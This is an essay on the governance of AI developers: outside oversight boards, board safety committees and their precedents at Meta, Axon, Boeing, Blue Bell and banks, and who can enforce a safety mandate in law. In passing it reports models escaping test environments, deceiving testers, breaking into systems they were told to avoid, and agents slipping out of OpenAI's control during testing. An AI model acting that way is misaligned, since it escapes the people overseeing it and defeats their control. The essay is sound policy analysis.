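On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender, and cut back automatic enforcement against less serious violations.

The changes affected far more posts than the Oversight Board could ever review, and Meta did not need the board's consent for any of them. The board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. In April, in its first decisions to take the changes into account, it criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked the company to examine their effects on human rights. The board continued to rule on individual posts under the rules Meta had rewritten.

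Meta defended the new policy by arguing that its systems had been removing too much harmless speech. A board with a veto over general rules might have blocked a reasonable change, and nobody elected its members to decide what Americans may say about immigration. Still, the episode shows a gap in the board's design, because Meta can comply with every ruling while deciding on its own what future rulings will be about.

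An AI developer could do the same. It might promise to follow an outside board's rulings on whether each model meets the developer's safety framework, then raise the framework's thresholds a week before a launch. The board would have to approve the model, because it would meet the new thresholds. To give a board real authority over releases, a developer would have to let it rule on changes to the framework too, or at least delay those changes until after the release in question.

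### The bodies compared

The table uses the five choices identified by Schuett and colleagues.

| Body | Responsibilities | Legal form | Members | Decisions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's two councils | Review projects; recommend measures against AGI risk | Internal | Executives and staff | Advice and internal review | Company staff |
| Deployment Safety Board | Review strong models before release | Joint body of two companies | From Microsoft and OpenAI | Clearance expected, but Microsoft reportedly bypassed it | Supplied by the two companies |
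| Google's 2019 council | Discuss AI ethics | Outside group with no separate powers | Eight, chosen by Google | Advice only | Four meetings a year planned |
| Axon's ethics board | Advise on police technology | Outside group | Eleven in 2022; first ones appointed by Axon's directors | Advice only | Small fees; staff support from the Policing Project |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Rule on posts; advise on policy | Trust and separate company | 22 in 2023; a committee of members proposes new ones | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | About $20 million a year, paid in advance |

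A board's formal authority does not reliably predict its influence. Axon's board could only advise, but it kept a product off the market for years. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve models before deployment, but Microsoft reportedly bypassed it. Schuett and colleagues argue that most of a board's value depends on its members' willingness and ability to pursue its mission. Both matter, but Axon's members had plenty of each in 2022, and neither helped them with a plan they had not seen.

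Advice seems to work best when the company asks for it early, little revenue is at stake, and the public will see the answer. All three conditions applied to face recognition at Axon in 2019. A frontier model a week before launch usually meets none of them, since the company has spent a great deal on it, competitors are close behind, and the evidence is confidential. An outside board would need stronger rights in that situation than Axon's board had.

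### Could an outside board rule on model releases?

The Oversight Board normally allows itself up to 90 days to decide a case, and between 48 hours and 30 days for an urgent one. That is tolerable for most posts because Meta can restore a photograph it wrongly removed, though the owner still loses something from the delay.

How much harm a board can prevent by ordering a company to withdraw a model depends on the kind of harm. If criminals use a newly released model to run scams at a steady rate, and the board has it withdrawn 90 days after release, the order prevents about 75% of the first year's harm (275 of 365 days). But if the company publishes the model's weights and people copy them on the first day, the same order prevents almost none of it. The order would also come too late if the model helped someone build a biological weapon in its first month.

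A board that oversees releases has to act before they happen. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to do so, but it consists of OpenAI Foundation directors. No major AI developer appears to have given that power to a fully outside council.

Meta's procedures would need to change for a board that reviews model releases. Its Oversight Board's bylaws require eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and, except in an emergency, two days' notice for remote ones. A developer might finish testing a model on Thursday and want to release it the following Tuesday. A small panel of on-call members could review the model in that time if they had followed it from early in its training. Members who first saw it on Friday could do little more than check management's summary for contradictions.

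#### What happens when the board does not decide

Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or voting requirement can bias a board towards inaction. Whether that blocks a release or lets it go ahead depends on what happens when the board does not act.

If a nine-member board needs six votes for any decision and three members are absent, the remaining six must all agree. One supporter of a model can then keep the board from stopping its launch if the company may proceed unless the board objects, while one opponent can block the launch if the company needs the board's approval. A company that requires a large majority in its charter may therefore sound careful while leaving its board nearly unable to stop anything where launches go ahead by default.

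Schuett and colleagues mention that a contract could also let the company's directors overrule the outside board, but only by at least as large a majority as the outside board had. If nine of twelve outside members (75%) voted to hold a model back, a company with seven directors would need six of them to vote to release it. A narrow vote by the outside board would therefore be easier to reverse than a lopsided one. This seems a sensible compromise for a company nervous about giving outsiders a veto, as long as the directors have to disclose publicly that they overruled the board.

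Even a binding contract has limits, because the worst legal consequence of breaking one is usually that the company has to pay. If a model is worth $2 billion in its first year and the contract sets a penalty of $10 million, a determined management could break the contract and pay the penalty.

#### What would carry over from Meta's design

Advance funding is the easiest feature to copy. Putting three years of money in a trust would let members oppose a launch without worrying about the next year's budget, and the cost would be small for a developer that spends billions on computing power.

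An oversight board for an AI company could publish its reasons, as Meta's Oversight Board does, but in less detail. Meta's board can describe a disputed post in full, while an AI board could not explain in public exactly how a model might help someone make a virus more infectious. It could still publish how it voted, which of the company's arguments it rejected and what the company had to change. Outsiders know less than that about the votes of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

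An outside board at an AI developer could not rely on appeals to bring it cases, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Users know when Meta has deleted their posts and can complain, but nobody outside a developer knows about an unreleased model. The developer would have to report every model that met some objective test, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Board members would also need their own sources of information, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that members build relationships with a few trusted employees.

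The hardest difference to overcome may be how much a single ruling affects the company. Meta handles billions of posts, so a ruling against it on one post matters little. A developer may release only a few major models a year, so a binding decision about one model is closer to a decision about the company's strategy. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to create a board this powerful because it would limit what the company can do.

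Review after a release would not prevent a catastrophe in the first week, but it would better inform judgments about later launches. A board could examine a launched model for several months, with full access to records of misuse, and set conditions that the developer must meet before releasing its successor. It could also compare the developer's predictions with what happened. If the developer had said its filters would stop 99% of dangerous requests and they stopped 80%, the board would have good grounds to ask for more the next time.

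#### Relying on the board too much

An outside board can weaken existing safety work. Schuett and colleagues worry that other teams will assess risks less thoroughly if they think the board will catch whatever they miss.

Suppose staff catch 80% of dangerous releases on their own, and a new outside board catches half of the rest. Together they catch 90%. But if the staff relax and catch only 60%, the combined total falls to 80% (60% plus half of the remaining 40%). The company would then have spent several million dollars on a board and a trust without catching any more dangerous releases than before. These figures are invented, and staff might just as well work harder if they knew that outsiders would read their analysis. A company can encourage that by showing the board who did each assessment and telling staff which checks the board will not repeat.

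#### One board for several companies

An outside board could contract with more than one developer. Schuett and colleagues note that this would let it build up more expertise and spread its costs. Chief executives who are asked to delay a release often reply that a competitor will launch anyway. That argument would be much weaker if the same board applied the same standard to both companies.

Each company would have to trust the shared board with its secrets, and competition authorities would want to be sure that rivals weren't using the board to agree on launch dates. A mistake by the board would also affect every company that relied on it, so each would still need its own safety staff to catch what the board missed.

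### OpenAI's advisory groups

OpenAI has set up several outside groups since 2025, mostly with narrow tasks. In April 2025, while it was trying to restructure, it formed a commission to advise on its nonprofit's philanthropy. The members included labor leader Dolores Huerta, Apple director Monica Lozano, attorney Jack Oliver, and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a health foundation. Daniel Zingale, who had advised California governors of both parties, was the group's convener, according to OpenAI's *Nonprofit commission advisors*.

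Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) questioned the commission's timing. OpenAI needed California's attorney general to accept its restructuring, and a commission of respected Californians might help persuade him that the company still cared about its charitable purpose. That suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI's question to the commission was a good one even if its motive was selfish, and the commission's answer was not especially convenient for the company.

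The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) told the board that it had heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations over three months. In its July report, the commission called for continued and stronger oversight by the nonprofit and argued that AI was too consequential for a corporation alone to govern, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. OpenAI had already announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control, so the commission cannot take much credit for that decision. In OpenAI's *Nonprofit Commission Report*, the directors thanked the members and called their contributions valuable, but the commission had no power to require anything more.

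In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of researchers on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising the company, posing questions and helping define healthy uses of AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally, including about parental controls. Asking them while it was still designing a feature is a good sign, since advice is easiest to follow then.

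In September 2026 OpenAI began working with a group of outside mathematicians after one of its internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's task as guiding how the company reviews and communicates such results. Mathematicians can tell OpenAI whether a proof is ready to announce and how to avoid flooding their journals, but whether a model able to find such proofs is safe to deploy is a separate question.

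The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 appealed to the Mission Advisory Council, whose members and powers do not seem to be public. The California Attorney General's memorandum does not mention the council. It does mention a Mission & Strategy Committee, but that is a committee of the Foundation's directors who must be available to meet the attorney general twice a year. An employee deciding whether to bring the council a complaint would have no good way to tell whether it has much influence.

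### Who speaks for the public?

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission wrote that the organizations it had consulted represented more than seven million Americans. The commission engaged with about 500 individuals, or roughly one for every 14,000 of those people. A nurse whose union took part may never have heard of the commission, and may disagree with what the union told it. OpenAI also chose the commissioners, who collected the public's opinions on how to spend charitable money more than they represented the public.

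Involving the public in release decisions would be harder, partly because those decisions combine technical questions with judgments about which risks are worth taking. Suppose specialists estimate that a model would speed up the search for new drugs and add a one in 10,000 chance per year of a serious epidemic. A biologist can judge that estimate much better than a bus driver can. But the biologist has no special authority on whether the benefit is worth the risk, and the bus driver would be just as exposed to the epidemic. Schuett and colleagues write that deciding what level of risk is acceptable is extremely hard, and that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most.

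A developer could have specialists estimate the risks of each model, as they do now, and ask a panel of ordinary citizens to recommend how much risk its thresholds should allow. The panel's members would be chosen by lot, like a jury, paid for their time, and convened every year or two. They would not need to see trade secrets or meet at short notice before a launch, and it would be hard to accuse them of wanting a job at the company. Whoever prepared their briefings could still sway them, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the experts who appeared before them.

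The developer could ignore such a panel as easily as Axon ignored its ethics board. Doing so would be more awkward if the developer had promised to publish the panel's recommendation next to its own thresholds and explain any difference. If the citizens accepted a risk of one in a million and the company chose one in 10,000, readers would at least know that the company was accepting a hundred times as much risk on their behalf.

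## Safety committees in food, aviation and banking

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee dates from 2024, and Anthropic's trust has chosen a majority of the company's directors only since April 2026. Neither arrangement has been in place long enough for anyone to measure whether it prevents disasters. Food companies, aircraft makers and banks have used similar arrangements for longer, and courts, accident investigators and economists have examined the results.

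### The duty to oversee

The oversight duty under Delaware law comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), a case that settled before trial. Federal investigators had spent four years examining whether employees of Caremark, a health care company, had broken laws governing health care providers. Shareholders then sued the directors in a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, had to decide whether the settlement was fair. He approved it even though it gave shareholders little, because he thought the claim was weak. The terms included a new compliance committee of four directors.

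Allen explained that directors owe the company a good-faith effort to ensure it has systems for getting timely, accurate information to senior managers and the board (McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020). He also warned that a claim against directors for failing to do this was possibly the hardest to win in corporate law.

The most important test of directors' duty of oversight involved Blue Bell, a large ice cream maker in Texas. In 2015, listeria bacteria from its plants contaminated its products, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder sued, using the board's minutes as evidence. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, sets out the allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage.

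| Date | What managers knew | What the board's minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory reported listeria twice, on January 20 and 24 | Nothing about listeria on January 29 |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests; three tests for other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from a Texas environmental agency |
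| September 2014 | Listeria tests kept coming back positive, ten times over the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Texas officials had reported listeria in Blue Bell samples six days earlier | No discussion of listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, and its board set aside no regular meeting time for the subject. Nothing required managers to send the directors important safety reports. The directors argued that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and had to follow government food rules, and that managers regularly briefed them on "operational issues". A lower court accepted this defense and dismissed the suit.

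The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Strine reasoned that managers' compliance with routine rules did not show that the board had any way of learning whether the ice cream was safe. Directors must make a good faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting, and then pay attention to it. They have a lot of freedom in designing it. A committee would be one way to meet the duty, but a fixed quarterly discussion with mandatory reports from managers might also be enough.

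### Why these suits are hard to win

A shareholder has to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness. The shareholder must show that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or had one and consciously ignored it. The court does not ask whether the system worked well. For this reason, Delaware judges dismissed suits over faulty General Motors cars that had killed people and over Citigroup's losses of billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

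The decision to sue normally belongs to the board, so shareholders must first give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could make it impartially. The Blue Bell case nearly failed at this step by a single vote. The lower court thought that W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief, was independent of chief executive Paul Kruse because he had once voted against Kruse on whether one person should be both chief executive and chairman. But Kruse's family had given Rankin his career and led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. The Supreme Court doubted that Rankin could decide impartially whether to sue Kruse, which is a much more personal decision than a vote on corporate governance. Likewise, a director of an AI company might be independent enough to vote to delay a model but not to judge whether to sue an old friend for misconduct.

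Even this victory only allowed the suit to continue. The Blue Bell case settled in 2020 for $60 million, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to create a safety committee and a weaker reason to make it a good one. OpenAI's committee, which receives briefings and has sometimes asked for more data, would probably meet the basic requirement even if it misjudged a dangerous model. A developer whose directors heard about safety only when the chief executive chose to mention it would be in a much worse legal position.

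### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors to go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). According to the complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss the subject regularly. Its audit committee dealt with risk more generally. After the first crash, the board waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional.

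Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no real system for overseeing safety and that it ignored the warning of the first crash. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of product safety cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability.

The directors settled that November for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson to whom some employees could take concerns. Because the case ended before trial, no court found that better board oversight would have prevented either crash.

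Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, two months after the Blue Bell ruling, to oversee safety in both design and manufacturing. Its first chair was a retired admiral.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, then closed it without replacing four bolts. No one had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

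The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with its process for removing parts. Its official finding of cause does not mention Boeing's directors or their safety committee. A separate expert panel convened by the FAA reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of the company's safety culture. This finding is closer to a board's job, but it does not attribute the accident to the committee either.

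The accident shows that a company can have a committee with the right responsibilities and still lack basic control over its factory. Directors could not fairly be expected to notice four missing bolts, but they could have noticed the repeated problems with removed parts, for example by asking for a monthly count of jobs with missing records. It is not publicly known whether the committee received such figures or what it did with them. One accident also cannot show how many others the committee may have helped prevent.

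### What bank studies found

Banks offer better evidence because there are many of them and their losses are easy to measure. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US required the parent companies of large banks to have a risk committee on the board. The largest also had to appoint a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole company and reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

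*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) tests whether strong risk management protected banks before those rules existed. It covers 72 listed parent companies of US banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and scores each company on six facts for every year from 1994 to 2009.

Four of the six facts are about the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had at least one independent member with experience in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than average. The economists combined the six using a statistical method that sets the weights from how the facts vary together, so they did not have to choose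 the weights themselves.

They then compared these scores with "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower. For a company with the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would be a drop to about 4.1%. Tail risk was only about 5% lower in a version of the analysis that did not adjust for lasting differences between companies.

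Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these results because they could not adjust for every lasting difference between companies.

A cautious bank may hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages. If its caution explains both, giving a reckless bank the same kind of officer might change little. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk controls in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks. Further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but the economists acknowledge the two explanations are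 very hard to separate.

The study is also weaker evidence for board committees than it first appears, because most of the score depends on the risk officer. It measures losses to shareholders, and a bank's share price would reflect harm to the public only as far as investors expected the bank to pay for it.

A newer study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), came closer to testing cause and effect. The post-crisis law forced some banks to create a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer when they might not have chosen to. The study compared these banks with others that already complied, and banks just above the law's size thresholds with banks just below. It found no effect on risk from either requirement.

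Both results can be right. A bank that wants a strong risk officer will probably give that person good pay and real influence, while a bank that only wants to satisfy the law can hire someone and ignore them. Ellul and Yerramilli considered this possibility. An effect could also exist but be too small for the later study to detect. Still, that study's findings are a reason to doubt that legally requiring a safety committee would do much by itself.

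### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had grown from about $50 billion in assets in 2017 to more than $200 billion, mostly by taking deposits from technology companies and their investors. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

On May 31, 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and a California regulator told Silicon Valley Bank's directors that their oversight was inadequate. The risk committee had never met privately with the chief risk officer, and it relied heavily on the chief executive to judge that officer's performance. The board lacked members who had managed risk at a large bank. Internal auditors had left the risk department out of their audit plans for both 2020 and 2021, and the board's audit committee had not effectively challenged this.

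Only one of these faults, a committee with no financial experience, would have lowered the bank's score in the 2013 study. Researchers can count meetings from public documents but cannot easily learn whether the risk officer ever speaks to directors without the chief executive present.

The chief risk officer had left in April, after supervisors and the bank concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size. A committee of senior risk staff, many of them new, did her work until the bank filled the post in December. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review of the collapse, notes that supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation but chose not to because the bank was looking for a replacement.

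The bank's problems were much older than the vacancy. It had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, and it had bought most of its bonds by the end of 2021, when it still had a chief risk officer. The vacancy was still badly timed, because it coincided almost exactly with a rise in a key interest rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank dealt with the latest breach of its limits by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, without reducing the actual risk. Around the same time, it removed financial hedges that would have protected it from rising rates. A new officer might have objected to both changes.

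Silicon Valley Bank's directors had almost no time to act once customers lost confidence. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion on March 9 and another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The failure was expected to cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $16 billion.

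The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that Silicon Valley Bank collapsed first of all because its directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Federal Reserve supervisors were also at fault, because they did not see how vulnerable the bank was and acted too slowly on the problems they did find. They had rated the bank's management satisfactory for 2018, 2019 and 2020, partly because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet led to losses.

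### What AI developers can copy

The most useful lessons from these industries are easy to adopt. A committee can meet the head of safety without the chief executive and have a say in the safety head's pay. It can also require managers to report certain events, so that they don't decide case by case whether to pass on bad news. Blue Bell's managers told the board about a good audit but not about positive listeria tests. At OpenAI, early warnings about models escaping their test environments in 2026 did not reach the people who needed them. A rule could require staff to tell the committee within 24 hours whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system.

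Settled standards made Blue Bell's and Boeing's failures clear. Ice cream should not contain listeria, and a mechanic knows how many bolts should hold a door plug. AI developers cannot copy these standards, so an AI committee often has to decide what counts as safe as well as whether a model meets that standard, as OpenAI's did with Astra.

Settled standards are not enough if a company can change how it measures itself against them, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its deposits. An AI developer could do something similar by dismissing a worrying test result as unrealistic. The developer might be right, so the committee should not forbid such changes, but it could require approval from someone outside the team that wants to release the model.

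#### Learning from small failures

Food makers can test their factories every day, and airlines can study thousands of near misses for every crash. AI developers can also learn from small failures, such as models that deceive testers or break into systems they were told to leave alone. A committee could track how often these failures happen and how quickly staff report them. It is less clear how well such failures predict a catastrophe, because there have been too few AI catastrophes to compare them with.

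This also makes it hard to tell whether AI safety committees work. The bank study had up to 1,152 yearly records (72 companies over 16 years), while six AI developers observed for three years provide 18. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a good committee would halve it. The chance of no catastrophe in those 18 records would be about 83% without good committees and 91% with them. These risk figures are invented, but they illustrate why a few years without a catastrophe would be poor evidence that an AI safety committee is effective.

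#### Inspectors

Banks and aircraft makers also have government inspectors who know the company well. The embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic are only a partial substitute because, unlike bank supervisors, they cannot order a company to fix anything. Supervisors gave Silicon Valley Bank's directors three months, in a letter, to produce a plan for better oversight.

Silicon Valley Bank failed anyway, about nine months after the letter, and FAA inspectors did not make Boeing fix its records before the door plug blew off. In both cases the inspectors had legal authority and some knowledge of the problem but did not press hard enough. Good profits made the bank look safer than it was. An AI developer with a popular new model and no serious accidents could easily look safer than it is to its directors.

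## Who can enforce a safety body's mandate

Bank supervisors could order Silicon Valley Bank to change, although they were slow to do so. An AI developer that ignores its own safety committee mainly risks lawsuits and fines, and very few people can bring those lawsuits or impose those fines.

### Shareholders

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for neglecting their duty to balance profit against other interests. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law reserves these suits for holders of at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

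Investors valued OpenAI, which is unlisted, at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, so 2% of it would be worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, 2% was worth roughly $28 billion. But since the listing, an investor with about 24,100 Anthropic shares, worth about $2 million at that price, has been able to sue.

Winning a shareholder suit is harder, because directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Directors who read a committee's objection and released the model anyway, for reasons they could explain, would probably meet that standard. Delaware law also usually shields directors from paying damages for getting the balance wrong, so the realistic remedy is a court order. A shareholder who sues to hold back a profitable model is usually acting against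 their own investment, though a fund with ethical aims might sue.

Any shareholder can sue directors for breaching their duty of oversight, but has to prove bad faith. A written objection sent to the whole board would help, because it would prove that the directors had been warned. Blue Bell's shareholders had to argue from what the board's minutes left out.

### The public

The people a public benefit corporation is meant to benefit cannot sue under that law. Section 365 provides that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit.

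A hospital could still sue for negligence if a model destroyed its records. Its lawyers would want to use the safety committee's objection as evidence that the company knew about the danger. Even an advisory committee can therefore make a reckless release more expensive by putting its reasons in writing. But the hospital could sue only after the damage, not beforehand to make the company follow the committee's advice.

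### Nonprofit directors and trustees

The OpenAI Foundation is in the best position to enforce its own committee's decisions. It is a party to the contract that gives the committee its approval right, it owns far more than 2% of the company, and it can replace the company's directors. It could ask a judge for an emergency order within days.

However, the Foundation's board would ordinarily have to authorize that suit, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. A committee member who failed to persuade the board could go to an attorney general. California law also lets a charity's directors sue over a breach of its charitable trust, but OpenAI could argue that this rule does not cover a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware.

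Anthropic's trustees can replace the directors they elect without going to court. It is less clear who would act if the trustees neglected their own work. The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but they are unlikely to sue the trustees for being too lenient.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most ambitious private attempt to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, and his claims at trial included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

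On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026).

The verdict form covered only timing (The Decoder, 2026), so OpenAI won the case without a ruling on whether it had kept its promises. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

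Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge expected him to struggle, because when the deadline to sue passed is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Even a successful appeal might only lead to another trial.

Few people could bring a lawsuit like Musk's. He was a co-founder, a major donor and one of the richest people in the world, and he owned a competitor, which gave him a selfish reason to sue. The time limit may also bar claims by donors who wait several years to see whether a new oversight arrangement works.

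The case did bring out information that OpenAI had not volunteered, including Kolter's account of the committee's two formal delays.

### State attorneys general

An attorney general can enforce a charity's purposes without being a donor or shareholder. A petition from advocates who accuse OpenAI of misusing charitable assets, published by the San Francisco Foundation, cites California cases holding that a charity's assets are dedicated to its purposes and that the attorney general must make sure they are used that way. This gives the attorneys general of California and Delaware authority over the OpenAI Foundation. They have no comparable authority over Meta or Anthropic, because no charity controls either company.

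Not For Private Gain lists specific rights that the 2025 agreements add, including regular meetings with the leaders of the Foundation and the company, and the attorney general's right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice, enough time to ask a court to block a merger, before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its special shares.

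None of these rights requires OpenAI to report that it has overruled its committee. The attorney general would have to ask at a meeting or hear about it from someone else. He could then demand documents and sue, but he could not simply order the company to withdraw the model.

He also decides for himself whether to act, and neither OpenAI nor its critics can force him to agree with them. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that if OpenAI's structure hurt its share price in a listing, Jesse Fried would not be surprised if the company asked to modify the 2025 agreement. A coalition whose letter the Economic Security Project publicized wants California to examine, before any listing, whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight.

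### California's suit over the 2026 incidents

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack. Around October 1, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena. On November 16, he sued both the company and the Foundation in San Francisco.

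California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about those tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

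California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

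The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not charity law or the state's AI safety law. The older laws it cites are attractive because Bonta does not have to show that anyone overruled the committee, and because the penalties can be large. California can seek up to $2,500 for each act of unfair competition. If a court treated each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though judges often award far less.

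Bonta's experience also shows how hard it is for outsiders to get information from a company. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is one side's allegation, but if a state official with subpoena power has this much trouble, a shareholder or donor will probably have more.

The lawsuit against the Foundation may establish what its committee knew before the attack. But it also makes the Foundation a co-defendant with the company it oversees, which gives the Foundation a reason to avoid saying publicly that the company withheld something from the committee.

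### California's SB 53

None of the three main AI laws requires a company to have an independent safety committee.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| Internal governance | Developer publishes its own practices and must follow them | Much the same | Developer assigns oversight, management and assurance of risk to named people or bodies |
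| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the EU's AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Independent safety committee | Not required | Not required | Not required, but one accepted way to comply |

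SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices for carrying out the framework. The company chooses those practices, so it could give a committee of outsiders a veto or leave everything to the chief executive.

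The attorney general can seek a fine if a company doesn't follow a practice it has published. If a company promises in its framework that no model will launch without the committee's approval, launching one without that approval breaks the law. If it only promises to "consult" the committee, it can hear the committee's objection and launch anyway. A cautious lawyer will therefore suggest the weaker wording. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

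The fine is small for a company of this size. A model that brings in $2 billion a year earns $1 million in about four and a half hours. Bad publicity would probably worry the company more.

#### Reports that reach directors

SB 53 has one rule that applies directly to boards. Large developers must give safety employees a way to report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on what is being done, and share the reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Employees can also go to the attorney general, and the company cannot lawfully retaliate.

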